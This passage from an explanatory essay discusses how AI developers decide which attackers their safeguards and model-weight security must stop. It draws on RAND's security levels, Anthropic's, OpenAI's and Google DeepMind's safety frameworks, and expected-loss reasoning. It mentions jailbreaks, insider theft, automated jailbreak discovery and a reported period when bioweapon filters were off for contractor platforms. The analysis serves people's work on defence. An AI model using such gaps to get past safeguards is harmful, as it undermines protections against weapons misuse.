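The attempts are unlikely to be independent, because one person can share a working jailbreak with all the others. A user who gets an answer from a chatbot still needs materials, equipment and skill, so perhaps only a tiny share of successful attempts would lead to an attack. Nobody knows that share, and measuring it would require waiting for attacks that kill people.

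A defender may also have good reason to spend more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe. An email provider can make up for a bad month later, but a society cannot make up for the loss of millions of people. This supports giving severe outcomes extra, but not infinite, weight.

### Which attackers AI companies plan for

Institutions seldom use any of these rules explicitly. Most decide which attackers a safeguard should stop, and include stronger attackers as the possible harm grows. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security against theft of a model's parameters, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 opportunistic professionals, and level 3 criminal gangs and insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable state hackers,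 and level 5 their top-priority operations.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, uses similar tiers in its recommendations for the whole industry.

| What the AI can do | Attackers that developers should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| Help people make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams, including opportunistic thieves of the model |
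| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Well-funded teams, with security roughly at RAND's level 4 |
| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | Teams backed by the most capable states, and malicious insiders up to the chief executive |

The attackers in the first row need only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. A team in the second row might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. The weapons would have to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but Anthropic says it is concerned with teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors". The severity of the harm therefore determines how strong a defence to build, but the defence only has to stop plausible attackers.

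Anthropic's own plans are more modest than its recommendations. It expects to meet the standard in the first row but does not guarantee it against attackers who keep adapting. For the second row, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones and extend them to the most likely routes to new weapons. For the third row, it plans ambitious security research but says it cannot guarantee safety on its own.

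The policy also records Anthropic's decision in May 2025 that ASL-3, the set of safeguards it uses for models in the first row, did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, or insiders working for a state, from stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. Few employees could steal the model, so they added little to the risk. Anthropic was comparing numbers of attackers, much as one would in an expected-loss calculation. This makes sense for weapons that novices might build with a chatbot's help, but much less sense if a single thief could pass the model to a government weapons programme.

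Offensive hacking is another gap. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that it is not one of the policy's four threats, even though it accounted for more of the changes in Anthropic's latest risk report than anything else.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers hacking. For biological and chemical weapons, it has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could help novices with basic technical training create known threats, and "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its safeguards for Critical capabilities. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach, and published a second document explaining how its practices fit Californian and European rules.

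That August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened safeguards and prepared another version of the framework.

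Anthropic used the same reasoning in 2025, when it turned on the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic science training build a weapon. A rule like this depends on a judgement about what the model can do, which the company can at least test, rather than on an estimate of how many people will try to build a weapon. But it can trigger expensive safeguards when the evidence is merely unclear, and somebody still has to decide which attackers those safeguards should stop. According to WDBO, Anthropic said its safeguards on 2025 models were aimed mostly at novices because those models could not have given a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research.

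In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended RAND's level 2 for models that could give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Level 2 is not designed to stop organised criminals, insiders or states, so it leaves a model that could help with biological weapons open to theft by fairly capable attackers.

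Official guidance leaves much of the choice to companies. Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to state which attackers their security is meant to stop. They have to include insiders, as well as outsiders who do not work for a state, and consider what their models can do now and may soon be able to do. The American terminology of Vassilev and colleagues defines terms for an attacker's goals, knowledge and access, but it has no tiers and no rule for deciding which attackers a system has to withstand.

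Perhaps no company can yet stop the strongest attackers. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's announcement of the new policy, RAND considers robust protection against state-level attackers "currently not possible" and thinks it will require help from national security agencies. If no defence can stop them, minimax gives no reason to prefer one defence to another, as with attack C in the earlier example, so a company has to consider which weaker attackers it can stop.

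A developer can still make the strongest attackers' work harder. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system meant to find more serious jailbreaks than all the participants in the company's reward programmes combined. The company reported in October that it had met this goal, which it hoped would help it stay ahead of state-backed attackers. Outperforming several hundred paid participants is a real achievement, but it is weak evidence about what a government team could do.

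### Whether severity justifies unlimited spending

If a harm is large enough, even a tiny probability of it seems to justify any expense. By that reasoning, a company should withdraw every model that contains any knowledge of biology, and governments should spend without limit on any disaster anyone can imagine.

One reply is to ask what a particular measure would achieve. If a catastrophe would do harm $H$, and a measure costing $C$ reduces its probability by $\Delta p$, the measure is worth buying when

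$$\Delta p\,H>C.$$

Suppose $H$ is $10 trillion. A safeguard that lowers the probability by one in a million is worth $10 million, but a further one that lowers it by one in a billion is worth only $10,000. There is therefore a limit to how much is worth spending, even when the harm is enormous. Nobody can measure probabilities so small, which weakens this reply. But tests can show whether a safeguard makes an attacker's work much harder, and that helps indicate whether $\Delta p$ is large or negligible.

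Another reply is to compare the risk with others that people accept. Schneier's *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1* quotes an argument that terrorism outside war zones kills about as many people as accidents with home appliances. Deaths from terrorism in the United States and Canada would have to rise 35-fold to reach one in 100,000 people a year, a level at which, by established conventions, a risk starts to become unacceptable. This is a good argument against spending much more to prevent attacks like those of the past. It has little bearing on a man-made pandemic, because a few decades without one are weak evidence that such an event is very rare. If the probability were 5% a year, there would still be about an 8% chance of fifty years without one.

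A safeguard also achieves less when attackers can go elsewhere. If one chatbot refuses to help a would-be poisoner but another gives the same help, the first company's filter prevents little harm while still inconveniencing many biologists. Anthropic gave a related reason for no longer promising to pause on its own if it could not make its models safe enough. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this collective action problem as the company's main justification for the change.

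Every company can use the same excuse. If three developers each decide that attackers would use one of the other two models, none of them will protect its own. Anthropic's policy has some checks against this. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other models are just as dangerous, the board and an independent trust have to approve it, and the company has to acknowledge a high risk even when its own contribution to it is small. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is good.

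In practice, companies devote substantial but limited resources to protecting against the strongest attackers. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to make its models harder to steal. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Its chief executive considered six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

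Defenders who worry about the worst case also have reason to look for gaps in existing defences that are easy to exploit. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the company's filters did not cover the platforms on which contractors rated its models. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that vetted them could not have screened out even the least capable attackers in Anthropic's plans. An attacker hired by one of these firms during those months would not have needed a jailbreak to get past the filters.
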